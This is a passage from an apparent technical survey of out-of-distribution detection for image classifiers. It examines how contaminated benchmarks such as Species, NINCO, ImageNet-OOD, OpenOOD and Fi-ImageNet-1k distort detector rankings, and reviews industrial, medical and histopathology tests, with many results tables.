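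Suppose a test set has 1,000 images, all labelled OOD, and 400 of them contain a known object. Detector A recognises most of those objects and detector B misses most of them.

| | Accepted, of 400 with a known object | Accepted, of 600 without | Measured FPR95 | True FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 360 | 120 | 48% | 20% |
| Detector B | 160 | 180 | 34% | 30% |

A is better on the images that really are OOD, yet the benchmark puts B ahead by 14 points.

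*In or Out?* gives the example of a photograph of a flying fox (not an ImageNet class) with oranges (a known class) in the background. A vision transformer recognised the oranges with enough confidence to pass the threshold, which counted as an error. A ResNet-50 mistook the animal for a squirrel monkey, but its confidence fell below the threshold, so the result counted as a success.

To measure how common the problem is, the same researchers looked through 400 random images from each of the most widely used test sets and set aside the unclear cases. The second column of the table gives some of their counts, which have a standard error of at most 2.5 points. The last two columns are calculated for a perfect detector. If a share c of the images is contaminated and these images score like ordinary ID images, its FPR95 is 0.95c and its AUROC is 1 − c/2.

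| Test set | Images with an ID object | Perfect detector's FPR95 | Perfect detector's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 57% | 70% |
| Species | 57.0% | 54% | 72% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 40% | 79% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 24% | 87% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 19% | 90% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 5% | 98% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 2% | 99% |

The true limits are probably milder, because many of the ID objects are small or half hidden, and images containing them score lower than a typical ID image. Still, on Species, more than 85% of one strong detector's apparent errors were images that contained an ID object. This may also partly explain the worse-than-chance results that Hendrycks and colleagues reported on Species.

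Removing the contaminated images improves detectors' measured performance, sometimes by a lot. With a vision transformer, FPR95 on Species fell by 25.6 points for MSP and 33.2 points for the Mahalanobis distance. On Places it fell by 19.6 and 26.3 points. The Mahalanobis distance improved more than the older MSP, so contamination had hidden some of the progress.

### NINCO and its unit tests

The main product of that work is NINCO, short for "No ImageNet Class Objects". It has 5,879 images in 64 classes, more than half of which are species. Its creators chose each class by hand and inspected every image. They interpreted ImageNet's class names strictly, removing photographs of the Sumatran orangutan because one name of ImageNet's orangutan class is simply "orangutan", although another of its names refers only to the Bornean species. They kept the northern elephant seal because it is not a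 sea lion.

While inspecting an image, the people who built NINCO could see a vision transformer's five most likely ImageNet classes as a reminder. This may have made them slightly more likely to notice the objects that such a network recognises. They also chose varied and difficult classes, so an average over NINCO doesn't predict the error rate in any particular application.

In tests of eleven detection methods across many networks, MSP was surprisingly hard to beat consistently. With a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the Mahalanobis distance, its relative version and ViM all clearly beat MSP, and the plain Mahalanobis distance with this kind of network was the best combination of all. On other networks, the plain version was often worse than MSP. Only relative Mahalanobis and scores based on cosines between features and class averages improved on MSP fairly reliably. MaxLogit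 also beat MSP on average with the transformer, but its gain came from the easy classes and it was no better on the hard ones.

NINCO keeps its classes separate, so it also shows which classes a detector fails on despite a good average. The best combination accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, usually as sea lions, and 91% of the cat-faced spiders. People would struggle with those too, but the combination also accepted 84% of the doughnuts (as bagels) and 73% of the chicken quesadillas (as burritos). The fur seals can be told apart, since a transformer trained to classify ImageNet-21K, which has a class for them, labelled 92% of them correctly.

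*In or Out?* adds 17 "unit tests", each a set of 400 synthetic images that any detector should reject, such as plain black frames, single colours and noise. A detector fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of the images. ViM, Mahalanobis and relative Mahalanobis each failed several tests on at least 21 of 26 models. On a pretrained ConvNeXt, ViM and Mahalanobis accepted every black, white and grey image, while MSP rejected them all. These failures matter because a covered or broken camera can produce such frames.

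The cosine scores failed several tests on only seven of the 26 models, probably because they ignore the length of feature vectors. Short feature vectors make the Mahalanobis distance unreliable on blank images. Mahalanobis++, which also removes the effect of length, has since done well on NINCO.

### New classes or a new look?

Even if a test set contains none of ImageNet's classes, a detector could recognise its images by their framing, camera or style. NINCO's images may differ in these ways because they come from other sources than ImageNet's. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2024) built *ImageNet-OOD* to minimise this covariate shift. They took all their images from ImageNet-21K, which was collected and labelled in the same way as ImageNet-1k. Rozumnyi and colleagues' Fi-ImageNet-1k goes further and uses images from ImageNet-1k's own validation set.

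ImageNet-21K is full of near-duplicates of the 1,000 classes, so most of the work was in choosing what to leave out:

- They removed the 1,000 classes along with every broader and narrower term in WordNet, from which ImageNet takes its labels. "Frozen dessert", for example, includes ice cream.
- They removed all organisms, because WordNet's biological categories are inconsistent. "Herbivore" contains pictures of cattle, but WordNet doesn't list cattle under it.
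- They removed classes that a network might reasonably treat as part of a known one. A network trained only on dogs and vehicles may in effect have learned "animal" and "vehicle", and it is then unclear whether a cat is new.
- They spent 20 hours picking classes that people can tell from ImageNet's by eye, which excluded violas (too like violins) and aqualungs (nearly always on a scuba diver), and six more hours checking for mislabelled images.

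This left 31,807 images in 637 classes. The next table gives AUROC averaged over 13 convolutional networks. The first two columns of figures use ImageNet's validation images as ID. The last column uses ImageNet-R, a set of restyled pictures of known ImageNet classes, as ID and ImageNet-OOD as OOD. Max-Cosine is a version of MaxLogit that leaves out the length of the feature vector.

| Method | ImageNet vs OpenImage-O | ImageNet vs ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-R vs ImageNet-OOD |
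|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6 | 79.8 | 48.0 |
| MaxLogit | 87.9 | 80.5 | 40.4 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 79.9 | 38.9 |
| Max-Cosine | 85.8 | 80.7 | 36.3 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 | 35.9 |
| ASH-B | 90.1 | 79.5 | 46.2 |
| ReAct | 82.7 | 63.4 | 35.0 |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0 | 64.8 | 37.8 |

ASH-B leads MSP by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O but trails it slightly on ImageNet-OOD. The largest gain over MSP on ImageNet-OOD is 0.9 points, for Max-Cosine. (The paper's caption gives 0.7, which is MaxLogit's gain.) OpenImage-O has little contamination, so label errors can't explain the difference. Yang and colleagues conclude that the newer scores mostly respond to how an image looks. Every method is below 50% in the last column, though MSP is the least affected. Each method therefore usually ranks a restyled picture of a known class as more anomalous than an ordinary photograph of an unknown one.

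Unknown classes might simply look more like ImageNet than drawings do, so a further comparison used groups of images that were equally far from ImageNet according to a network trained on a different collection. Energy, ViM and ReAct still detected the restyled pictures more easily than the unknown classes. Another example is a zoomed-in photograph of an ostrich. The classifier's confidence in the label was still 98%, and MSP still ranked the image above 95% of the ImageNet-OOD images. Zooming in lowered its rank from above 99% of those images to above 84% by energy and about 61% by ViM and ReAct.

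Yang and colleagues' evidence against the newer scores is strong for convolutional networks, but they did not test any other models, including the pretrained transformers on which feature distances did so well on NINCO. ImageNet-OOD also excludes all organisms, so it has no unfamiliar fish or spiders, the kind of near miss that makes up much of NINCO. Liang, Hou and colleagues have since reported gains over MSP on ImageNet-OOD with CLIP. Some users won't mind if a detector flags odd-looking pictures of known things, particularly if the classifier tends to get them wrong, although MSP was also the best at flagging wrong answers in Yang and colleagues' study.

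### OpenOOD and the older test sets

OpenOOD v1.5, by Zhang and colleagues, has become the common benchmark for newer work. With ImageNet as ID data, the near-OOD sets are NINCO and SSB-hard, which consists of ImageNet-21K classes close to ImageNet's in WordNet. The far-OOD sets are iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O, and no longer include SUN and Places.

In July 2026, De la Jara and colleagues published two checks on the older suite as reasons for using OpenOOD instead. They found the same photograph of an igloo in both Places and ImageNet's validation set. The two files have the same size and framing and differ only in compression, so a benchmark that uses both sets labels the same picture both ID and OOD. One duplicate has no noticeable effect on a score, but it shows that nobody had compared the collections image by image.

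The second check measures how similar the OOD images are to ImageNet's. It splits ImageNet's validation set into a gallery and a held-out set, each with 25 images per class. Each held-out image is scored by its cosine similarity to the closest gallery image, using CLIP's image vectors, and the threshold is set so that 95% of held-out images pass. When 5,000 images from each of the four older OOD sets are scored against the same gallery, between 93.7% and 99.3% of each set also pass. This simple detector's FPR95 is therefore about what random guessing would give, or worse.

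The test shows that many of these "far" images are ordinary photographs that closely resemble something in ImageNet. De la Jara and colleagues say that the range is not a contamination rate. The iNaturalist plants are among the four sets, and only 2.5% of them contained an ID object in the earlier count. A detector can still tell the "far" images from ImageNet's by other means. For instance, nearest neighbours in ResNet-50's own features reach an AUROC of about 90% on OpenOOD's far sets, two of which come from the older suite.

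OpenOOD has the same problem. Among the images checked, 41.6% of those in SSB-hard and 25.6% of those in Textures contained ID objects. The Textures figure was 20.0% in a version from which other researchers had already removed four overlapping patterns.

### When the "unknown" class was in the training data

Including the OOD class in the training data can also reverse a result. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) tested a detector on scanned documents and got an AUROC of 32.6%, far below chance. The split used memos as the OOD class to make a hard near-OOD test, but memos were also one of the model's training classes and were in the data used to fit the detector. The detector therefore scored memos as in-distribution. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained the model, the same detector scored 91.1%, and the AUROC for Mahalanobis distance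 rose from 55.5% to 93.7%.

When this leak occurs, a simple classifier trained with the labels can separate the "unknown" class almost perfectly, because the network learned to do so, while detectors fitted only on ID data do badly. Balachandran turned this pattern into a test and tried it on image classifiers for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It detected 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and raised one false alarm in 32 clean cases. For the same classes and networks, the better of two unsupervised detectors scored 25% to 78% when the class was in the fitting data and 81% to 100% when it wasn't.

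He then applied the test to 24 standard pairs of ID and OOD data sets. It flagged one, a CIFAR-100 network with CIFAR-10 as OOD data, which he attributes to the two sets' closely related categories, not to a leak. Taking the OOD images from a separate data set, as most benchmarks do, therefore seems to avoid the problem. The audit didn't cover ImageNet, which some benchmarks split into ID and OOD classes. In ImageNet-X, for example, half of ImageNet's classes count as OOD. Noda and colleagues used it with CLIP, but running it on an ordinary classifier trained on all 1,000 classes would create this leak.

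### Tuning without OOD images

For ImageNet, OpenOOD uses OOD images from OpenImage-O to choose settings such as ASH's percentile or ReAct's cap, and OpenImage-O is also one of its three far-OOD test sources. The tuning and test images are different, but the chosen settings may still suit OpenImage-O better than the OOD images a deployed detector receives.

Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, tuned several leading detectors on different OOD sets and found that the results could vary enough to change which detector came out ahead. Their alternative uses only the training data:

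1. Pick some training classes at random and call them OOD.
2. Train a new network on the remaining classes.
3. Repeat this with other random choices, and find the detector settings that give the best average AUROC at separating the held-out classes from the rest.
4. Use those settings with the original network, which knows all the classes.

The approach avoids Balachandran's leak because each new network is trained without its held-out classes. The table compares it with OpenOOD's tuning for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. VRA and PLF, both activation-shaping methods, have three and seven settings respectively, while the other methods have one each.

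| Detector | Near-OOD AUROC, OpenOOD tuning → held-out classes | Far-OOD AUROC, OpenOOD tuning → held-out classes |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 77.4 → 77.4 | 93.7 → 92.6 |
| ASH | 78.2 → 78.2 | 95.7 → 95.3 |
| Nearest neighbours | 71.1 → 71.5 | 90.2 → 89.9 |
| VRA | 77.8 → 75.3 | 94.9 → 91.9 |
| PLF | 76.8 → 78.1 | 95.3 → 91.9 |

Detectors with one setting lose at most about a point when tuned without OOD images. VRA and PLF lose around three points on far-OOD images. Part of their published far-OOD performance may come from tuning on OpenImage-O. But held-out ImageNet classes may also be poor tuning data for far-OOD detection, because they are closer to near-OOD images than to far-OOD ones.

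Mondal and colleagues also compared their method with tuning on random noise or on adversarially altered ID images, neither of which needs real OOD data. Their method was usually better for detectors with more parameters to set. They say it did best on all five ImageNet test sets for PLF with ResNet-50, but in their results it did best on three. The method also takes a lot of compute, which weakens the main appeal of these detectors, that they need no training. Mondal and colleagues tried six numbers of held-out classes with five random choices each, which means training 30 extra ImageNet networks to set one detector's parameters.

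### Near-OOD gains in 2026

Papers continue to report progress on OpenOOD's near-OOD sets. *Don't Replace, Complement* (Shin and Kim, 2026) adds a second signal, called PLUS, to existing scores. The method trains a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds each feature vector from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. For each class, it keeps the 16 directions that the class's training images activate most. For a new image, it computes a Mahalanobis distance within the 16 directions of the predicted class, puts this distance and the original score on a common scale, and adds half the distance to the score. The weight of one half is the same for every network and data set, and the scaling uses only ID images, so nothing is tuned on OOD data.

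PLUS raised near-OOD AUROC in all 126 combinations of 18 detectors and seven networks. The table shows some of the gains.

| Base score | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 73.5 → 78.1 | 76.0 → 79.3 | 76.8 → 80.0 |
| Energy | 62.4 → 73.3 | 75.9 → 80.7 | 73.2 → 79.0 |
| GEN | 76.3 → 79.7 | 76.9 → 81.1 | 79.0 → 81.6 |
| ASH | 53.2 → 70.5 | 78.2 → 81.3 | 46.5 → 70.8 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 80.0 → 81.5 | 76.7 → 80.5 | 78.2 → 80.7 |

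The large improvements are for scores that did badly on the network being tested. The best score on each network gained between 1.5 and 3.2 points. The best combination for each network beats plain MSP by 8.0 points on the ViT, 5.3 on ResNet-50 and 4.8 on Swin-T, well above the 0.9 points that Yang and colleagues found on ImageNet-OOD. Sixteen randomly chosen directions gave essentially no benefit, so the gain doesn't come merely from adding a second score. Performance on far-OOD images sometimes drops slightly. For example, adding PLUS to Mahalanobis++ on the ViT lowered far-OOD AUROC from 93.3% to 92.3%.

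These gains are real under OpenOOD's protocol, but the best combinations in the table still accept about six in ten near-OOD images as in-distribution. On ResNet-50, ASH with PLUS reaches about the same near-OOD AUROC as SCALE reached alone in 2023. OpenOOD's near-OOD sets don't include ImageNet-OOD, so some of the improvement could come from differences in how people collected the images. Contamination, on the other hand, lowers the measured scores. If OpenOOD's copy of SSB-hard has as many ID objects as the sample in *In or Out?*, even a perfect detector would average only about 90% AUROC over the two near-OOD sets, and the best scores are closer to the limit than they appear.

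## How do the methods do on naturally occurring odd images?

The cleaner test sets described so far mostly contain classes that researchers picked from other collections. ImageNet-O instead consists of photographs that fooled a classifier, and Fi-ImageNet-1k of photographs that ImageNet's annotators had put in the wrong class.

### ImageNet-O

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, took the full ImageNet collection, removed the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1k, and kept images that a ResNet-50 confidently assigned to one of those classes. Graduate students who had memorised the class list then picked 2,000 clear photographs. One shows a Tyrannosaurus, which looks like the triceratops class in ImageNet-1k. The photographs are unaltered, but they were selected using a network's errors, so they are a deliberately hard sample of real images.

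With 200 of the ImageNet classes as ID data and OOD as the positive class, MSP on a ResNet-50 scored an AUPR of 16.2%. Guessing would score about 16.7%, because OOD images made up a sixth of the test set. The ResNet-50's score is low partly because the OOD images were selected from a ResNet-50's confident errors. But DenseNet-121, which wasn't used in the selection, scored 16.1%, and the best vision transformer reported, DeiT-base, reached only 24.8%, so different networks evidently make many of the same mistakes. MaxLogit did slightly worse than MSP across more than ten models.

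In 2026, Rozumnyi and colleagues got an FPR95 of 18.0% and an AUROC of 95.8% on ImageNet-O, using EVA02-L with Mahalanobis++ (the Mahalanobis distance on features scaled to unit length). This result and the earlier one use different measures and ID classes, so the exact improvement can't be calculated, but it is clearly large.

Some of the gain may come from EVA02-L's training data. The network learned to classify ImageNet-21K, the source of ImageNet-O's photographs, before its final training on ImageNet-1k. Hendrycks and colleagues warned that ImageNet-O becomes trivial for models trained this way. This overstated the effect on networks of the time, since pretraining a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-21K raised its AUPR only to 21.9%. In the 2026 tests, the best score accepted 69.2% of the images on a ResNet-50 without extra data and between 18% and 38% on seven larger backbones. Two of the seven,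 DINOv2 and DINOv3, learned their features without labels, and the best score still accepted only 30.6% of the images on them, so training on labels for the "unknown" classes can't explain the whole gain.

### How the annotators found 655 odd images

Fi-ImageNet-1k, a preprint from September 2026, uses anomalies already in ImageNet's validation set. ReImageNet, another 2026 project, had relabelled all 50,000 validation images and left 2,597 without a class. Its annotators marked 474 of them "no ImageNet-1k class" and the other 2,123 "uncertain". Rozumnyi and colleagues then tried to identify what each of these images shows.

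For every image, the annotators had a free-form description from GPT-5.4, the results of a reverse image search, the original label, the ImageNet classes that a vision-language model ranked closest, and a list of classes that people often confuse with the original one. They worked in three stages:

1. Two annotators independently judged each image to be OOD, ID or ambiguous. A verdict of OOD required a specific name for the object and no ImageNet object anywhere in the picture.
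2. If the two agreed, their verdict was final.
3. If they disagreed, a third annotator joined them. The image counted as ambiguous unless all three reached the same verdict.

This left 655 OOD images, or 1.3% of the validation set, with 522 different labels. Another 962 images showed an ImageNet object, and 980 remained ambiguous. Even the firmer of the two earlier flags was unreliable. Of the 474 images marked "no ImageNet-1k class", 205 were OOD and 197 contained an ImageNet object.

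The annotators classed 358 of the 655 images as fine-grained, meaning the object is closely related to its original label. Examples are a tayra labelled as a weasel, a black-footed cat labelled as a lynx and a concert tuba labelled as a French horn. The other images are more loosely related to their labels, such as a cloudy sky labelled "wool" and a hexagonal pattern labelled "honeycomb".

### Results with 21 scores

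Rozumnyi and colleagues ran 21 post-hoc scores on eight backbones. For ID data, they used the 48,365 validation images that were neither OOD nor ambiguous. The table gives FPR95 for three scores and for the best of the 21 on each backbone.

| Backbone | MSP | ASH-S | SCALE | Best of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 85.8 | 86.4 | 86.3 | 80.2 |
| SwinV2-B | 78.0 | 95.1 | 93.7 | 73.3 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 78.0 | 95.9 | 77.7 | 69.2 |
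| ViT-B/16 | 78.3 | 95.7 | 70.8 | 69.0 |
| DINOv2-g | 79.1 | 96.3 | 71.6 | 68.7 |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | 77.3 | 86.7 | 73.9 | 67.8 |
| EVA02-L | 70.5 | 87.2 | 68.2 | 65.0 |
| DINOv3-7B | 80.2 | 94.2 | 72.5 | 64.4 |

The lowest figure, 64.4%, comes from relative Mahalanobis++ on DINOv3, a network with 6.7 billion parameters. Mahalanobis++ or its relative version is best on six of the eight backbones. The best score beats MSP by 5 to 16 points, but even the best result leaves nearly two thirds of the odd images undetected. Another 22 classifiers did no better. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K helped in all seven pairs of networks that differed only in this respect, but by an average of just 4.7 points.

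The scores that reshape activations or weights did worst as a group, mainly because of ASH-S and DICE. ReAct and SCALE each have a lower FPR95 than MSP on six of the eight backbones. But on ResNet-50, where activation shaping is usually tested, none of the four methods beats MSP, and ReAct accepts 96.9% of the images. The training recipe may be part of the reason, since this ResNet-50 uses a newer one than the original. In the comparison of 56 ResNet-50s, ReAct and SCALE did much worse on the more accurate versions.

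The next table compares the set with others, using EVA02-L and the best of the 21 scores for each set. The last column uses the NINCO paper's small samples, which exclude images with ID objects.

| OOD set | FPR95, all images | FPR95, cleaned sample |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| OpenImage-O | 5.8 | 4.3 |
| NINCO | 16.9 | (already clean) |
| ImageNet-O | 18.0 | 12.3 |
| ImageNet-OOD | 18.8 | (already clean) |
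| Textures | 21.2 | 9.7 |
| SSB-hard | 33.1 | 24.0 |
| Species | 40.2 | 15.1 |
| IN1k-OOD | 48.2 | 35.7 |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0 | (already clean) |

Species looks like one of the hardest sets, but it is easier than NINCO once the known objects are removed. Known objects don't explain the difficulty of Fi-ImageNet-1k, whose FPR95 is nearly four times NINCO's and almost 30 points above that of the hardest cleaned sample.

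### Supplying the right names

Rozumnyi and colleagues used the same images to investigate why detection fails. They scored the images with eight CLIP-like vision-language models using NegLabel, which measures how an image's similarity is split between ID names and a list of negative names. They changed only the negative names between runs. The table gives FPR95 for the best model, SigLIP2-g, and the average over all eight.

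| Negative names | SigLIP2-g | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|
| None (best of seven other scores) | 71.8 | 77.8 |
| 5,000 WordNet words far from the ID classes | 68.9 | 74.6 |
| 500 outlier classes suggested by a language model (EOE) | 64.6 | 70.2 |
| About 19,600 lookalikes generated class by class | 51.3 | 58.6 |
| WordNet words and lookalikes together | 51.2 | 58.8 |
| The 522 true labels | 6.0 | 13.8 |

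To get the lookalikes, GPT-5.4 was asked to name 20 things that are easy to confuse with each ImageNet class but are not in ImageNet, such as a Dutch shepherd for the German shepherd. Using these names gave the lowest FPR95 of any method tested on the set, about 13 points below the best ordinary classifier. EOE also adds a penalty to the NegLabel score, so its row differs in slightly more than the names.

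With the true labels, SigLIP2-g misses only 6% of the images. Its image vectors must therefore contain enough information to tell a tayra from a weasel, and the detector fails mainly because "tayra" is missing from its list of labels. This result is about the features of vision-language models and doesn't show that the features of EVA02-L or a ResNet-50 separate the same images equally well.

The 6% is also lower than any real list could give, even one containing all 522 labels. A real list would include thousands of other names, some of which would match ID images and lower their scores. The threshold would then have to drop to keep accepting 95% of ID images. Something similar happened with the lookalikes, where FPR95 rose from about 59% with 20 to 40 names per class to 60.9% with the roughly 74 per class from all ten rounds of generation. The set also contains only objects that the annotators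 could name, and it leaves out the 980 ambiguous images, which might be harder to describe in words.

Lookalikes also help with only some kinds of unknown images. On iNaturalist plants, the average FPR95 was 40.4% with lookalikes and 1.2% with WordNet words, because the lookalikes need not include the right kind of plant. Combining the lists gave 5.2%. The combination was the best of the lists on NINCO, at 40.7%, but still far behind EVA02-L's 16.9%. No list or type of model is best on every kind of unknown image, so a user who doesn't know which kind to expect has no clear choice.

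### How far to trust the 65%

The small size of the set is not a serious problem, since the standard error of its FPR95 is below two points. When Rozumnyi and colleagues drew random samples of 655 images from each of the other test sets, the ranking of the 21 scores also stayed much the same as on the full sets. However, the two best scores on each backbone differ by less than three points, so these results don't show which is better. The researchers also picked the best of the 21 scores using the test images, so someone choosing a score in advance would probably do a little worse.

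How the images got into the set matters more. The people who originally checked ImageNet's images accepted all of these as examples of a known class, and would have thrown out anything obviously wrong. Fi-ImageNet-1k therefore contains images that fooled people, rather than a ResNet-50 as in ImageNet-O, so the 65% is an estimate for unknown objects that a person could easily mistake for known ones. It would be far too pessimistic for a camera that mostly records plainly different objects, but it may be about right for data that people gather by searching for a class name and then checking the results.

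ImageNet's training set may contain similar errors, since its images were collected and labelled in a similar way. If 1.3% of them are affected, that would be about 17,000 of roughly 1.28 million images. A classifier trained on several Denison barbs labelled "electric ray" would be right, given those labels, to accept another one. The barb would then be mislabelled but not novel, much like the memos that were in both the training data and the "unknown" class of Balachandran's document test. Rozumnyi and colleagues didn't check for this. Searching the training classes for the 522 labels and retraining a network without the matches would show how much these errors affect the results.

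The vision-language models provide some evidence that learned label errors don't fully explain why the odd images are harder. These models had no special training on ImageNet's labels, yet with MCM, which uses only the names of the ID classes, they accepted an average of 79.7% of the odd images, compared with 60.9% of those in NINCO. But the difference between the two sets is 19 points for these models and 48 for EVA02-L, so the training labels may also have an effect. The smaller difference could equally be because the vision-language models already did so badly on NINCO that their results had less room to worsen.

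The work is also new, and no one has independently checked it. Its authors plan to release the images only once the paper is accepted. Two of them also worked on ReImageNet, which supplied the candidate images. GPT-5.4 described the images to the annotators and later generated the lookalike names for the text experiment. If the annotators tended to adopt its wording, the lookalikes would match the true labels slightly too closely.

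### Industrial sorting

Odd objects might be easier to detect in images from a factory camera, which photographs similar objects under the same light, than in ImageNet's far more varied photographs. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested this in *ICONIC-444* with 3.1 million images from a prototype sorting machine, which photographs small objects as they fall past a blue background. They trained a ResNet-18 and a compact transformer on four tasks, from telling apart seven almond products to classifying 324 kinds of food. The table gives FPR95 averaged over both networks, all four tasks and three training runs.

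| OOD images | MSP | ASH-S | ASH-B | GRAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other foods (near-OOD) | 68.8 | 62.5 | 86.5 | 35.7 |
| Non-food items such as glass and stones (far-OOD) | 60.7 | 49.6 | 80.5 | 19.8 |
| ImageNet and other public photographs | 57.2 | 55.7 | 82.3 | 0.0 |
| Synthetic images, such as simulated camera faults | 62.4 | 56.9 | 81.8 | 0.4 |

GRAM, the best of 22 methods, computes products of activations within the network's intermediate layers and checks whether they are typical of the training images. It detects nearly every holiday photo or broken frame, while MSP accepts more than half of them as food. ASH-S improves on MSP in every row, but ASH-B is much worse, so a result for ASH is unclear unless the variant is named.

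Krumpl and colleagues attribute the success of feature-based methods to the uniform images, whose features form compact, regular groups. Nearest neighbours and ViM, which use the last layer's features, also did well on the other foods, with FPR95s of about 44% and 45%. The networks were 93–96% accurate, so bad classifiers don't explain MSP's poor results.

FPR95 can still overstate how useful a detector is in this setting, because discarding 5% of good almonds is usually too expensive. If the machine must accept 99% of the good product, GRAM also accepts 54.6% of the other foods, and MSP accepts 87.8%. Some errors are serious even at the usual 95% threshold, where GRAM with the ResNet-18 accepted 91% of wood pellets and 58% of cigarette butts on the almond task.

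None of these are natural anomalies in the strict sense. The objects are real, and several could easily turn up in a food factory, but the researchers bought or collected each kind separately and left some kinds out of training. They also made 53 classes of defects by hand, for example by drilling holes in pasta and burning or painting other items. The results cover held-out classes in realistic images, and a contaminant that nobody thought to collect could be easier or harder to detect.

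### Medical images from other tumours and other operations

*OpenMIBOOD* applies the same idea to three kinds of medical data. In its MIDOG test, a classifier sorts cell images from one type of tumour, and the OOD images come from other tumour types in humans and dogs. Only some of the OOD slides also differ in scanner or staining procedure, so the data separate these technical shifts from changes in tumour type unusually well.

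This comparison uses AUROC because the published FPR95 figures for this test appear to give the share of ID images flagged instead of the share of OOD images accepted. The figures are all multiples of 1/251, and there are 251 ID test images. MDSEns, the best method, adds up Mahalanobis distances from all the network's layers and also uses ODIN's pixel step. The ASH variant is ASH-B.

| Images compared with the ID test set | MSP | ASH-B | MDSEns |
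|---|---|---|---|
| Same tumour type, different scanner or stain | 53.4 | 53.9 | 99.2 |
| New tumour types, different scanner or stain | 55.5 | 55.6 | 99.5 |
| New tumour types, same scanner and stain | 56.9 | 57.2 | 72.6 |
| Cell images from other collections (far-OOD) | 80.9 | 82.7 | 100.0 |

MDSEns scores almost perfectly in the second row, but mostly because it detects the scanner or the stain. It also separates the *known* tumour type almost perfectly when only the equipment has changed, and it does far worse on new tumour types when the equipment stays the same. A hospital might want to know about a new scanner, but the second-row result isn't evidence that the detector recognises unfamiliar tumours. MDSEns is still the best of the 24 methods in the third row, where MSP and ASH-B are close to chance.

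The third row is also the most similar to Fi-ImageNet-1k, where new objects come from the same source as the known ones. In both, feature distances beat MSP, but by much less than in tests where the source changes.

The second test, PhaKIR, uses a classifier that identifies surgical instruments in frames from gallbladder operations. The near-OOD frames show other instruments, and on them the average AUROC is 50.2% for MSP, 40.2% for ASH-B and 97.1% for MDSEns. On frames from robotic operations on pigs, MSP and ASH-B fall to 34.6% and 17.8%, so the classifier is more confident about these instruments than about the ones it was trained on. Their features lie close to those of the grasper, one of the training instruments. The far-OOD frames show eye operations and growths in the bowel, and on them MSP averages 32.5%, ASH-B 65.1% and MDSEns 98.5%.

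The third test uses a classifier that distinguishes brain scans of Alzheimer's patients from those of people with normal cognition. The OOD scans include brains with strokes or tumours. Methods that use only the classifier's output averaged an AUROC of 52.1%, compared with 92.1% for feature-based methods.

The diseases and instruments are real, but almost all the images count as anomalies only because the researchers paired one data set with another. An exception is the smoke in some of the gallbladder videos, which comes from the operation itself and sometimes hides the instrument. The benchmark treats these frames as known classes with a changed appearance. MDSEns detects heavy smoke with an AUROC of 84.4%, which is a useful warning if the classifier can no longer identify the instrument and oversensitivity otherwise.

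### Dying cells and staining faults in mouse livers

The anomalies in a study of mouse livers are closer to what a laboratory would encounter. In *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance*, Graf, Patel and colleagues (2026) trained a vision transformer to label every pixel of a tissue slide as healthy or as one of several known kinds of damage. They left out two categories to serve as OOD data: apoptosis, in which single cells die, and faults from staining or processing the slides. Both arose naturally in ordinary tissue and laboratory work, although the researchers knew about them and chose them in advance.

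Their detector uses the Mahalanobis distance from unit-length features to the class that the network predicts. They compared it with several scores that need no OOD data, but not with ASH. ReAct is the method in the table most similar to ASH. The table gives percentages of pixels. At each method's chosen threshold, about 0.3% of healthy pixels triggered an alarm of some kind.

| Method | OOD pixels labelled healthy | OOD pixels not flagged as OOD | Known damage flagged as OOD |
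|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 30.3 | 69.7 | 1.5 |
| ReAct | 31.5 | 67.0 | 3.1 |
| Energy | 21.2 | 46.0 | 2.1 |
| Mahalanobis, one threshold | 0.3 | 1.0 | 28.1 |
| Mahalanobis, a threshold for each class | 0.1 | 10.6 | 3.6 |

The first column matters most for safety, because a pathologist may only glance at tissue that the system labels healthy. The system labels almost a third of the unfamiliar pixels healthy with MSP and ReAct, and almost none with the Mahalanobis distance.

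With a single threshold, however, that detector also rejects more than a quarter of the damage it was trained to recognise. Known kinds of damage tend to lie further from their class averages than healthy tissue does, and healthy tissue largely determines where a shared threshold falls. Graf and colleagues therefore set a threshold for each predicted class. This removes most of the false rejections but assigns about a tenth of the unfamiliar pixels to some known kind of damage, so the pathologist would still look at those areas. Setting the thresholds required no OOD images, whereas in the tests on factory and medical images the methods' settings could be tuned on some.

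The detector also found anomalies that nobody had planted, including several unlabelled spots that a pathologist then confirmed as dying cells and a scanning fault on slides from a separate drug study. But it also flagged some healthy tissue in that study, because the cells contained little glycogen, a stored sugar, and most of the healthy training tissue was rich in it. On six slides from untreated mice, most false alarms were at the edges of the tissue or smaller than a cell nucleus, and Graf and colleagues expect simple filters to remove them. The evidence covers one organ in one species and two held-out categories, and neighbouring pixels from the same lesion are not independent tests. The error rates for other rare lesions could therefore be quite different.

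## How are unknown objects in real scenes detected?

Most of the tests so far involve a single decision about a whole image. But a street photograph may show twenty cars and pedestrians of the kinds a network was trained to recognize and one camel, which it wasn't, so a method also has to locate the unknown object. An object detector draws a box around each object and names it, while a segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel. The scores developed for classifiers can be applied to both kinds of network, but each kind introduces its own errors.

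### Objects that a detector ignores

A detector typically starts with about a thousand candidate boxes per image, each with a score for every known class. It discards boxes below a confidence threshold, usually chosen for the best results on the known classes, and many designs also remove near-duplicates. A post-hoc score such as MSP or energy then uses the logits or features of each remaining box.

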